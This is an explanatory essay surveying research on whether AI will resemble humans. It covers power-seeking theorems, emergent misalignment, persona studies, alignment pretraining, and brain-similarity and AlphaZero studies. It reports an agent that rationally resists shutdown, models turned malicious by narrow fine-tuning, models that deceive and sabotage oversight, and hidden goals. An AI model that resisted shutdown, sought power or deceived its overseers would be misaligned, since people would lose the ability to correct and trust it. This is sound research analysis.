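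The example illustrates Tarsney's Proposition 1. An agent that stays on has every lottery that shutdown offers and at least one more, which Tarsney writes as L(off) ⊂ L(on). According to the proposition, whenever one set contains another in this way, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the larger set. The larger set is always at least as good, and for some goals it is better. The agent isn't certain to choose it, because the smaller set may already contain the lottery it likes best.

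According to **Proposition 2**, the agent is certain to choose more power if the smaller set lies in the *interior* of the larger one. This means that, starting from any lottery in the smaller set, the agent could shift a little probability between outcomes in any direction and still have a lottery from the larger set. Suppose shutdown gives A, B and C a 1/3 chance each, because events take their course without the agent. If the agent stays on, it can move some probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. It can therefore do better than shutdown unless it is indifferent between all three, so it stays on with probability 1.

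Often, neither option's set of possible outcomes contains the other's. Suppose staying on lets the agent choose between A and B, while shutting down leads to C. If we replaced C with A in the shutdown set, that set would fit inside the other one. Tarsney therefore counts staying on as giving the agent more power, because when we don't know an agent's goals, our measure of its power shouldn't depend on which outcomes it can bring about. According to Proposition 3, a random agent is at least as likely to choose more power in this sense as less. In this example, it stays on with probability 2/3, the same proportion as in the vote over reshuffled rewards.

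In other cases, more power of this kind gives no advantage. In an example from Tarsney with three outcomes, an agent that goes up gets a fixed lottery, while one that goes down can choose between two.

| | Chance of outcome 1 | Chance of outcome 2 | Chance of outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, choice one | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, choice two | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the "up" lottery into one of the "down" lotteries, so going down gives the agent more power. But outcome 3 has the same chance in every row, so only outcomes 1 and 2 affect the decision. An agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 and down if it prefers outcome 2, and a random agent is equally likely to have either preference.

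Tarsney uses Propositions 1 and 2 to support some of the goals on Bostrom's list. A surviving agent can still choose to do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do, so survival only adds options. Free information is similar, because an agent can always ignore it. The support for acquiring resources is weaker because it depends on money or computing power helping with every goal.

The propositions also imply that an agent may take risks to gain power. Suppose it values the result of shutdown at 0.4 and the best it could achieve by staying on at 0.9. If it tries to resist shutdown and fails, it ends up with an outcome it values at only 0.1. If *p* is the chance of failure, resisting is worthwhile when 0.9(1 − *p*) + 0.1*p* is greater than 0.4. With these invented numbers, the agent would resist even if it had a 60% chance of failing.

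### Options that power can't rank

In most real choices, each option makes possible some things that the other rules out, so neither clearly gives more power. Tarsney proves that any measure of power that ranks every pair of options will sometimes fail to predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

His proof uses two kinds of control. With three outcomes, one option lets the agent rule out any one outcome it chooses, leaving the other two equally likely. The other option lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. An agent that is easy to please gives a utility of 1 to two of the outcomes and 0 to the third, while an agent that is hard to please gives 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest.

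| | Expected utility of ruling out one outcome | Expected utility of favouring one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. To predict which option more agents would choose, we need to know how common each kind of agent is, and we can't work that out from the assumption that the agent's goals are random.

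Tarsney thinks we can predict more if the agent has a good chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position could be better for it, whatever it wants. Real agents will never have that much control, but near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. An agent might still not pursue such power if the attempt would require giving up a lot, or if it could expect a very good outcome anyway.

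The argument is therefore more useful for prediction if a superintelligence could plausibly take control of everything than if there will be many powerful agents and none can hope to dominate the others. In the second case, seeking power may be dangerous, and an agent may have to give up other things it wants, as a human politician gives up a quiet private life.

Gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines a group of people ordering a pizza who are all so meek that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, which is the situation people fear with a misaligned AI. The propositions alone don't show that this situation will arise.

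### The assumptions behind the theorems

The mathematical versions of the argument rest on these assumptions:

- The agent has goals and chooses the best means to achieve them. For Turner and colleagues, this means getting as much reward as possible. For Tarsney, it means maximising expected utility.
- Tarsney's agent is certain that it will keep the same utilities and will go on maximising them.
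- We have no information that makes some goals more likely than others. Turner and colleagues give every reshuffling of the rewards an equal vote, and Tarsney's random draw doesn't favour any outcome.
- Tarsney's agent doesn't object to seeking power in itself.
- In Turner and colleagues' model, there is a finite number of states, the agent knows which one it is in, and it can never leave shutdown.

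None of these assumptions is about substrate, evolution or consciousness, so pointing out that a chip is not a brain doesn't answer the argument. A critic has to reject one of the assumptions or deny that the conclusions tell us much about real AI. Thorstad and his fellow philosophers Dmitri Gallow and Nate Sharadin have raised doubts of this sort, and in 2023 Turner added a note to his post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* calling the post "practically irrelevant to alignment".

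The assumption about goals seems the weakest, because developers don't choose an AI's goals at random. Tarsney accepts this and doesn't argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

Constraints still matter because they determine what an agent can do from each state. For example, a program with a backup can still reach other states after being switched off.

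## The case for predicting from how an AI is trained

An AI's goals depend on what developers train it on, which behaviour they reward, and how it applies what it has learned to new situations. If that is right, training is a better starting point for predictions than the human brain, which has a different history, or an abstract agent with no history.

Even simple systems can learn goals that nobody intended. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe researchers who wanted an AI to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the red brick over. An AI can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is well chosen. Another AI had to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. The cheese was in the upper right corner during training, so the AI learned to go to that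 corner, and the problem persisted even when the researchers sometimes put the cheese elsewhere.

A third AI learned to find a yellow diagonal line. When it later had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, it tended to go for the gem. Its training gave it no reason to prefer colour to shape, so the preference came from the way it learned. Nobody could have predicted that from the human brain or from theorems about agents with random goals.

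### How a language model comes to resemble people

A language model has no biological neurons or ancestors, yet it often behaves like a person. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes Claude, offer an explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*.

Training starts with *pre-training*, in which the network learns to predict text. Suppose the text is a story about Linda, who asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, the network needs some model of what Linda and David each believe and want. It learns to simulate real people, fictional characters and the AIs in science fiction. Marks and colleagues call these simulated characters *personas*.

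*Post-training* is all the training that comes afterwards. Developers show the network dialogues between a user and an assistant, and adjust it until the assistant gives the kind of replies they prefer. Marks and colleagues think this mostly selects and refines one character from the many the network can already play.

Their account explains some behaviour that is hard to explain otherwise. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It is hard to see why post-training would have encouraged this, but the model also learned from stories, in which people wear clothes. In another case, researchers wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, including a line about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", presumably because it had read the philosophers'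 thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips.

Whole brain emulation would copy the mechanisms behind a person's behaviour, including motives the person never expressed. Pre-training also draws on a human template, but it copies the behaviour that appears in text, and the model can use any mechanism that predicts the text. The model may therefore fail where a person wouldn't. For example, models with advanced mathematical skills have ranked 9.11 above 9.9.

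An emulation also has one template, the person it copies, whereas a language model has millions, including saints, murderers and fictional AIs such as HAL 9000. If you emulated a kind person, you could expect the emulation to be kind, at least at first. To predict how a language model will behave, you need to know which character its training has selected.

### Narrow training with broad effects

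If post-training selects a character, a little training in one kind of bad behaviour might select a bad character. Betley and colleagues found something like this in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

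Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the experiment at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), and also trained models on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They then tested the models on 44 unrelated prompts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained to give bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct answers had no such effect.

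The same thing happened when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which gives a model only a score for each answer and no examples to copy. Scores carry so little information that they seem unlikely to have created a malicious character from nothing. Some of these models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

Wang and colleagues also looked inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's activity into millions of simpler patterns. One pattern, which they call the "toxic persona", controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misbehaving models behave better. The pattern is also active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026)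 found similar patterns in four other models and searched a million web documents for text that activates them. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single pattern made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

The best evidence for the persona account comes from a small change to the original experiment, in which the user explicitly asks for insecure code. Training the model on the same flawed answers then no longer makes it broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. The answers are the same in both versions, so the different results must come from what the answers imply about the character who gives them.

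The effect is uneven, however. When Wang and colleagues' models learned to cheat on real programming tasks, they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted its answers to particular questions afterwards. So the outcome depends on what the model was already like as well as on the new training.

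These studies support the idea that an AI that never evolved could pick up a taste for domination from human writing.

### Emotions learned from text

Human writing also teaches models how emotions affect behaviour. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, such as calm and desperation. They found a pattern for each emotion by averaging the network's activity across its stories and subtracting the average for all the emotions. The patterns responded to meaning as well as wording. For example, they changed when the painkiller dose a user reported taking went from safe to dangerous and the rest of the message stayed the same.

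The researchers then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities, and used its choices to rate 64 activities the way chess players are rated. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping defraud elderly people scored 583. Strengthening the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and strengthening the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303. The patterns also affected how often the model cheated on tasks or flattered users.

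Sofroniew and colleagues don't conclude that Claude feels anything. A person's mood persists for a while, but they found no lasting emotional state in the network's activity. The patterns follow the emotion relevant to the passage the model is processing, although the model can look back at earlier passages.

We can therefore reasonably expect Claude to behave somewhat like a desperate person when its "desperate" pattern is strong. This comparison with humans does well on Bartha's test because we know the causal connection: desperate people behave in certain ways, other people write about it, and the model learns to predict what they write. The connection depends on this writing and doesn't require the model to have a brain.

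### What models read about AI

Because the assistant is an AI, its behavior may depend especially on what people have written about AIs. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four small language models from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added invented documents, about 1% of the data, that showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other. They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned but useful for many goals, as avoiding shutdown would be.

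| Text used in pre-training | Misaligned choices, scenarios like those in the added documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

All four models had the same architecture, so neither the hardware nor the abstract logic of having goals can explain the differences. Some of the effect lasted through identical post-training. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs then chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

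Less intuitively, the model that had read extra stories about bad AIs behaved better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer idea of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. The models only had to choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task, so these percentages don't measure how often a capable AI would misbehave.

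### Understanding an instruction

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language models make AI much safer. Their 2023 paper is about *language agents*, in which a program repeatedly calls on a language model to make plans and stores the agent's goals, beliefs and plans in a file as ordinary sentences. In one experiment, an agent called Sam Moore in a simulated town called Smallville woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking for votes.

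You can give a language agent its goal in ordinary language instead of as a mathematical reward. If you tell it to put red Lego bricks on top of blue ones, the language model won't interpret flipping a brick over as success. You can also tell it whether colour or shape matters, and add rules such as "do not harm humans". If the agent plans something dangerous, people or other AI systems can read the plan and stop it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast this with emulating a brain. Language agents copy *folk psychology*, the everyday pattern in which people act on their beliefs and desires, so people can understand them without anyone having to copy neurons.

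They illustrate the effect on risk with figures from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had put the chance of a catastrophe from loss of control at about 10% if somebody built human-level AI. Their more optimistic calculation reduces this to 0.05%, and their more modest one to 1.9%. The two results differ only in how much they assume language agents help at each step, so they show what the argument implies and aren't independent evidence for it.

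Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are clearly right that language models understand ordinary instructions far better than the Lego-stacking AI did. But a goal in a file guides the agent only if the language model is disposed to pursue it. They reply that the model has no incentive to mislead anyone, because nobody tells it that its answers are driving an agent. That reply is much weaker now that developers train models specifically to act as agents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also point out that a model with a secret long-term plan would have to store it in the agent's memory, where people could find it. This is still an obstacle to secret planning, provided people check the memory and can recognise the plan.

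By 2025 Goldstein had a more qualified view. Salib and Goldstein (2025) argue in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* that language models don't fit the classic picture of AIs with arbitrary, incomprehensible goals, but do bring risks of their own.

### Understanding a value and holding it

An AI can know exactly what people mean by "honest" and still lie. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, told a user how to steal without getting caught. Its developers had wanted it to give helpful answers to harmless questions, but it seems to have learned to be helpful even when the answer would do harm. Understanding the word "harm" better might not have changed that.

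Emergent misalignment shows the same gap between what a model understands and how it behaves. Wang and colleagues found that 200 examples of good behaviour were enough to reverse the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. More examples would probably have been needed if the model had lost its understanding of good behaviour, so the model seems to have kept that understanding while its behaviour changed.

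In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith accepts the distinction but thinks understanding still helps. Language models learn what "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean early in training, before developers begin to shape their motives, which makes it more likely that the motives will be built around those concepts. By contrast, evolution couldn't have made our ancestors want genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it.

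He also thinks pessimists often treat each case of strange behaviour as a sign that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as a sign that it is easier than they expected. He notes that when today's models do deceive people or resist shutdown, they mostly seem to be pursuing goals that people can recognise, such as finishing a task.

Carlsmith nevertheless finds it plausible that AI motives are stranger than they look, but he mainly argues that an AI can be safe anyway. If an AI is going to reshape the whole future according to its values, even a small error in those values could be disastrous. But an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power only needs to behave safely in the situations it encounters. Similarly, many image classifiers are reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes that no person would make.

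This lowers the standard that developers have to meet, but it makes the unfamiliar situations more important. Carlsmith agrees that strange motives are harder to predict in those situations, and he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on such motives to restrain an AI smarter than we are.

### Whether more training wears human traits away

The resemblance to people comes from pre-training, so more post-training could weaken it. For *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments. They compared how well language models predicted each response before and after post-training.

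Post-training made models worse at predicting people in almost every comparison. The average drop was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. These effects are small, but in the Qwen family the drop for instruction-trained models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the pre-trained versions got better at predicting people.

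The study measured choices in experiments, not kindness or ambition. One of the largest losses of human-likeness was in reasoning, where developers train models to give correct answers and people often don't. If a model stops making human reasoning errors, that is no reason to think it has become less decent. Further training can also make a model more human-like, depending on what the training rewards. When researchers trained a model called Centaur on people's actual responses, it became better at predicting people even in new experiments, by 0.28 standard deviations.

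Marks and colleagues expect more post-training to create more opportunities for goals that don't belong to any character. In the most worrying version, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the assistant only while that serves those goals. In a milder version, a company rewards a model for keeping users engaged, and the model learns to switch between characters until one holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it.

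They describe one experiment in which a preference did affect text outside the assistant's replies. In a message to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a user said they would flip a coin, then ask for help with a harmless probability problem if it came up heads or with poisoning a city's water if it came up tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the network typically showed no such preference before post-training. This shows that post-training changed more than the assistant's replies, but not that the network has hidden goals.

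Developers greatly increased post-training in 2025, but Marks and colleagues hadn't found the persona account any less useful for predicting behaviour. Their assessment is the impression of three people who work closely with one company's models, and they think it plausible that the account will become much less useful in future.

### A superintelligence that learns from its own experience

Some researchers want to train AI with almost no human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that AI agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from the results of their actions. They expect experience to "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data" (quoted in TechTalks, *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?*, 2025). Fortune (2026) reported that Silver was leaving Google DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence. In *Partnering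 with Ineffable Intelligence*, its investors Huang and Lin write that the plan involves no pre-training and no imitation.

If such a system became superintelligent, most of the reasons in this section for expecting it to resemble people would no longer apply. It would have no human characters to draw on, so we couldn't expect it to be kind because people are kind, or vengeful because people write about revenge. It might learn to understand us very well by observing us, but only after it had formed many of its goals. Like evolution, its developers would be unable to build its motives around concepts such as honesty, because it wouldn't have those concepts yet. They also couldn't begin by telling it in English what they wanted, so they would have to rely on rewards, as the Lego researchers did.

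A superintelligent AI's goals would probably include things that had regularly led to reward in training. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe two AIs that came to pursue a means as though it were an end. One collected apples in a world full of monsters, where shields protected it from attack. When researchers moved it to a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields. The other learned to open chests with keys in a world where keys were scarce, and later collected keys it had no use for.

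Power is useful for many goals, so an AI could likewise learn to value it for its own sake. This would differ from the instrumental power-seeking that Omohundro and Bostrom describe, because the AI might keep seeking power after it had all it needed for its other goals.

Whether this happens should depend on the environment the AI learns in. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go without human examples, but it had no opportunity to learn to value money or computers, because nothing outside the board affected its results. A system that learned by running simulated companies would have many such opportunities, and any drive for control it acquired could look very much like human ambition.

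A system that started with human writing and then learned mostly from experience is harder to predict. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that early lessons can survive later training, but they did far less post-training than Silver and Sutton have in mind. If a system had no early lessons from humans, developers would need to find a reward that made it care about people, which Byrnes calls "an unsolved problem" in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*.

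## Do brains and artificial networks reach the same solutions?

An AI that learned only from its own experience might still come to resemble people, if any mind has to deal with the world in much the same way. Something like this happened in evolution when vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved camera-like eyes because both needed to see. If the task determines how a mind works, brains and artificial networks that do the same job should end up alike, but if the hardware does, they should work differently even when they give the same answers. Researchers can check by recording what happens inside both.

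### Predicting a brain from a network

*Brain similarity* is how well a network's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity. To measure it, researchers show a monkey a large set of pictures while electrodes record from its inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that helps it recognise objects. They show the same pictures to an artificial network and record the activity of its units. Then they fit a formula for each electrode:

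*predicted response = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b*

Here each *z* is the activity of one unit in the network, and the researchers choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* to match the recordings as closely as possible.

A formula with enough weights can fit almost any data, so researchers test it on images they did not use to fit the weights. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, used responses to 2,560 images recorded from 168 electrodes in the inferotemporal cortex. They fitted the weights on 90% of the images, predicted the responses to the other 10%, and repeated this ten times. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses, divided by the highest correlation that the noise in the recordings allows.

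A high score means that a weighted sum of the network's activity contains much of the information in that part of the brain, but the two systems may compute it differently. The score also depends on how much brain data the researchers have, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that a network is half like a brain. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026), Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf found that using more recordings to fit the weights raised scores more than any change they made to the networks.

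### Seeing like a monkey

In 2013 and 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that units in networks trained to recognise objects responded to images much as neurons in the monkey inferotemporal cortex do. These networks predicted the neurons' responses better than a network trained directly to predict them. Nobody had tried to make the networks resemble a brain, so the similarity seemed to come from the task.

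A much larger 2026 study by Gokce and colleagues compared over 600 networks with eight sets of brain recordings, some from electrodes in monkeys and others from people in brain scanners or wearing sensors on their heads. The networks' similarity to the brain rose as they trained on more images and with more computing power, then levelled off in all eight sets.

Networks with different designs also ended up with similar scores. After very little training, a network modelled on the visual system's feedback loops scored well, while vision transformers, which have much less built-in structure, scored badly. With more training the gap narrowed, and some transformers overtook the brain-inspired design.

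This is good evidence against the view that silicon forces a completely different solution. But the networks shared more than a task, since they mostly trained on photographs that people had taken, and many learned to sort them into categories that people had chosen. The choice of images matters a lot. Gokce and Schrimpf found that training on handwritten digits barely improved similarity to the brain. Some of the similarity also comes from the networks' design rather than from learning. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, scored fairly well before any training. An AI with a very different design that learned from very different data might resemble the brain less.

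### After 70% accuracy

In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) compared networks' similarity to the brain with their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of naming the objects in photographs. Similarity rose with accuracy until accuracy reached about 70%, when the best networks explained about half of the variation in the monkey neurons' responses. Beyond that point, more accurate networks tended to have lower similarity scores.

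They found a similar reversal in recordings from monkeys looking at different parts of natural images. Of the networks they tested, 111 matched people's accuracy on a carefully relabelled version of ImageNet and four beat it. One of those four, released in 2023, was no better at predicting the activity of the monkeys' neurons than a small network from 2019.

Linsley and colleagues think that the most accurate networks recognise objects in ways that people don't. To test this, they built an online game in which players taught a virtual student by highlighting the parts of a picture that showed what the object was. They compared these highlights with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The network that matched people best captured about half of the variation in their highlights. More accurate networks matched people much less well and often relied on backgrounds, textures,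 or even watermarks.

The researchers then trained networks to name objects while relying on the same parts of the picture as people do. These networks predicted the monkey neurons' activity better, and their vulnerability to deliberately misleading images became more like people's. A change in training alone reduced the difference, which would be hard to explain if hardware had caused it.

### Decline or plateau

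Linsley and colleagues find a decline, while Gokce and colleagues find a plateau, even though both use some of the same monkey recordings. Their results probably differ mainly because they chose different networks and drew the trend differently.

| | Linsley and colleagues | Gokce and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Networks behind the trend | Ready-made networks, many trained on internet-scale data | Networks trained under controlled conditions, on at most 1.4 million images |
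| Brain similarity plotted against | Accuracy | Computing power, number of images and network size |
| How they drew the trend | Through the best-scoring networks, with a turning point allowed | With a curve that can rise and level off but can't fall |

The curve that Gokce and colleagues fitted has this form:

*S = E − A(X + 10^λ)^−α*

S is brain similarity, X is the amount of training data, computing power or parameters, and the other letters are constants chosen to fit the results. As X grows, the part after the minus sign shrinks towards zero, so S rises towards E and levels off. The curve would still show a plateau if the true scores dipped slightly at the end.

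Gokce and colleagues also compared brain similarity directly with accuracy, and found that similarity kept rising with accuracy even among their "high-accuracy" networks. But that group starts at 40% accuracy, so it includes many networks between 40% and 70%, where Linsley and colleagues also find a rise. A better check is the 12 ready-made networks that Gokce and colleagues left out of the fitting, some of which had trained on up to 2.2 billion images. Their brain similarity stayed close to the predicted plateau, which counts against a steep general decline, though 12 networks can't rule out a gentle one.

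The plateau is therefore the safer conclusion. The decline may well be real for the best-scoring networks, but it is less clear how large it is or how widely it applies. Either way, networks that already recognise objects well become little or no more similar to the brain as they improve. Gokce and Schrimpf described their earlier finding of a plateau as consistent with a 2023 version of the Linsley result.

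In the same 2024 paper, Gokce and Schrimpf also compared which objects networks and primates confuse with one another. On this measure of behaviour, larger networks trained on more data kept becoming more similar to primates. The fitted curve for behaviour heads towards a perfect score of 1, while the one for neurons levels off at 0.48. The rise towards 1 is extremely slow. If the curve holds, it reaches 0.9 only after roughly 10³² computing operations, but Gokce and Schrimpf warn that their curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested.

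So a network's mistakes can become more human while its internal activity stops becoming more brain-like and it relies on parts of the picture that people ignore. Such a network would pass a test based only on its answers, but it might fail on a photograph whose unusual background would not trouble a person.

### Language models and the problem of size

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looks for convergence by comparing 594 vision networks and 36 language models with brain scans of people viewing photographs. The language models couldn't take images as input, so they were given captions that people had written.

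Shen and colleagues tested, without fitting weights, whether pictures that produce similar activity in the brain also produce similar activity in the network. More capable models scored higher. The correlation between capability and brain similarity was 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision networks, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. For both, the gains in similarity shrank as capability increased.

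They also followed a few models through training and found that brain similarity rose before performance did. They suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards greater ability. The order is weak evidence for that, because a step that usually comes first may not be necessary, just as most babies crawl before they walk but some walk without ever crawling.

Other researchers have scanned people while they read or listened to stories. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis et al., 2025) reviews 25 studies that compare language models with brain scans, and uses them to test the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis". The hypothesis is that networks converge on a shared model of reality as they grow larger and more capable, because their data all come from the same world. If brains model that world too, larger language models should be more brain-like,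 and several of the studies found that they are.

Part of this result may be an artefact of the measurement. A larger model represents each word with a longer list of numbers, which gives researchers more to fit the brain data with and could raise the score even if the model had learned nothing. *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data* (Lin, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) therefore compared trained models with untrained ones that had lists of the same length. Its untrained models had up to 66 billion parameters, compared with at most 1.6 billion in earlier studies. After this correction, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed.

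Language models may still have something in common with brains. Another study in the review found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a developing child, were almost as brain-like as models trained on billions. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence as a whole supports the hypothesis. That seems too generous about size, since the studies that found a benefit from size would need the same correction before anyone could rely on them.

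Language models are also a poor test of whether the world leads different minds to the same solutions. They learn from human writing, so they may resemble us because they copied us. A better test would use a system that became superhuman without learning from human examples.

### What AlphaZero taught the grandmasters

AlphaZero is such a system, at least in chess, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the network's activity. The network had never seen a human game, and nothing in its training rewarded it for playing like a person.

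In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people don't have. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. They compared the continuation it selected with ones it rejected, and searched for a simple pattern of network activity that was consistently stronger in the selected one. They treated each pattern they found as a possible concept.

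They then kept only the candidates that were both teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they showed examples of it to an earlier version of AlphaZero and checked whether that version then chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They counted a concept as new if the network activity produced by AlphaZero's own games accounted for it better than the activity produced by human games.

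One surviving concept involves moving pieces across the whole board. In an example position, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's exposed king, and most players would go ahead with the attack. AlphaZero instead moves the queen away to regroup on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Four of the world's best players, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives their scores.

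| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but each tried only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage. The fourth solved just one more puzzle than before, and the group's total rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. No comparison group of grandmasters studied other AlphaZero positions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's general style. On one concept, a grandmaster found the right move before studying but missed the right move in a later puzzle.

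The study is still decent evidence that a superhuman system can have concepts that experts lack and can partly learn. It is much weaker evidence about whether people could learn all of such a system's concepts, because the researchers kept only those that were easy to teach to another network.

Schut and colleagues also speculate about why AlphaZero plays differently. Human players learn rules of thumb that AlphaZero never had, such as getting the king to safety early. AlphaZero also learned against an opponent as good as itself, so it looks for the best move against perfect play, whereas a person in a drawn position may complicate the game and hope for a mistake. Because its training included no penalty for long games, AlphaZero will choose a slow win where a tired human would simplify. The last two differences come from its opponents, its objective and the limits it works under, which is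 roughly what Griffiths would predict. They can exist alongside many shared concepts.

### From shared concepts to shared goals

None of these studies tested a superintelligence. Four of the networks were slightly better than people at labelling photographs, and AlphaZero is better at a board game. The vision results show why it is risky to extend a trend beyond what anyone has measured. Someone who looked only at networks with less than 70% accuracy could reasonably, but wrongly, have predicted that better ones would keep becoming more brain-like. Similarly, an AI that resembles us when it is about as capable as we are may resemble us less when it is far more capable. Judging by AlphaZero, it might share many of our concepts and also have some new ones.

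Even if this resemblance lasted, we would learn little from it about what an AI wanted. Most of the networks in the vision studies only label pictures and have no goals to compare with ours. We could infer similar goals from similar representations only if minds that see the world in the same way also want the same things. But two chess players can understand a position in exactly the same way and want opposite results.

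We also have good reason to expect perception to converge more than goals do. A robot that can't tell a staircase from a wall will do badly at almost any job in a building, so training for almost any of those jobs will teach it the difference. Working in a building doesn't favor a particular final goal in the same way, because the same knowledge can serve very different goals, just as a good map of a hospital is equally useful to a nurse and a thief.

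The vision studies also show little about motives, because they compare networks with recordings from the visual cortex, and Byrnes traces human desires to innate drives elsewhere in the brain. If he is right, a network could perfectly predict the activity of every neuron in the visual cortex and still have nothing like the parts of the brain that make people want things.

Shen and colleagues found that language models were especially similar to brain regions called "limbic," a word many people associate with emotion. But the people in the scanner were looking at photographs, and the researchers interpret the similarity as being about abstract concepts and meaning. The finding is not evidence that the models have human feelings or desires.

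López-Cardona and colleagues describe one study that deals more directly with values, in which researchers trained language models either on examples of moral reasoning or on brain scans of people making moral judgements. Neither kind of training consistently made the models more brain-like or better at moral reasoning. The result doesn't support the hope that making an AI more brain-like would also make it more moral, though it doesn't rule out the approach.

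Representations do matter to goals in another way, because a goal has to be about something the AI represents. The networks that relied on watermarks gave the right answers as long as the watermark appeared with the right object. An AI trained to care about people's wellbeing could similarly attach its goal to a concept that usually, but not always, coincides with wellbeing, much as the AI in the maze learned to head for the corner rather than the cheese.

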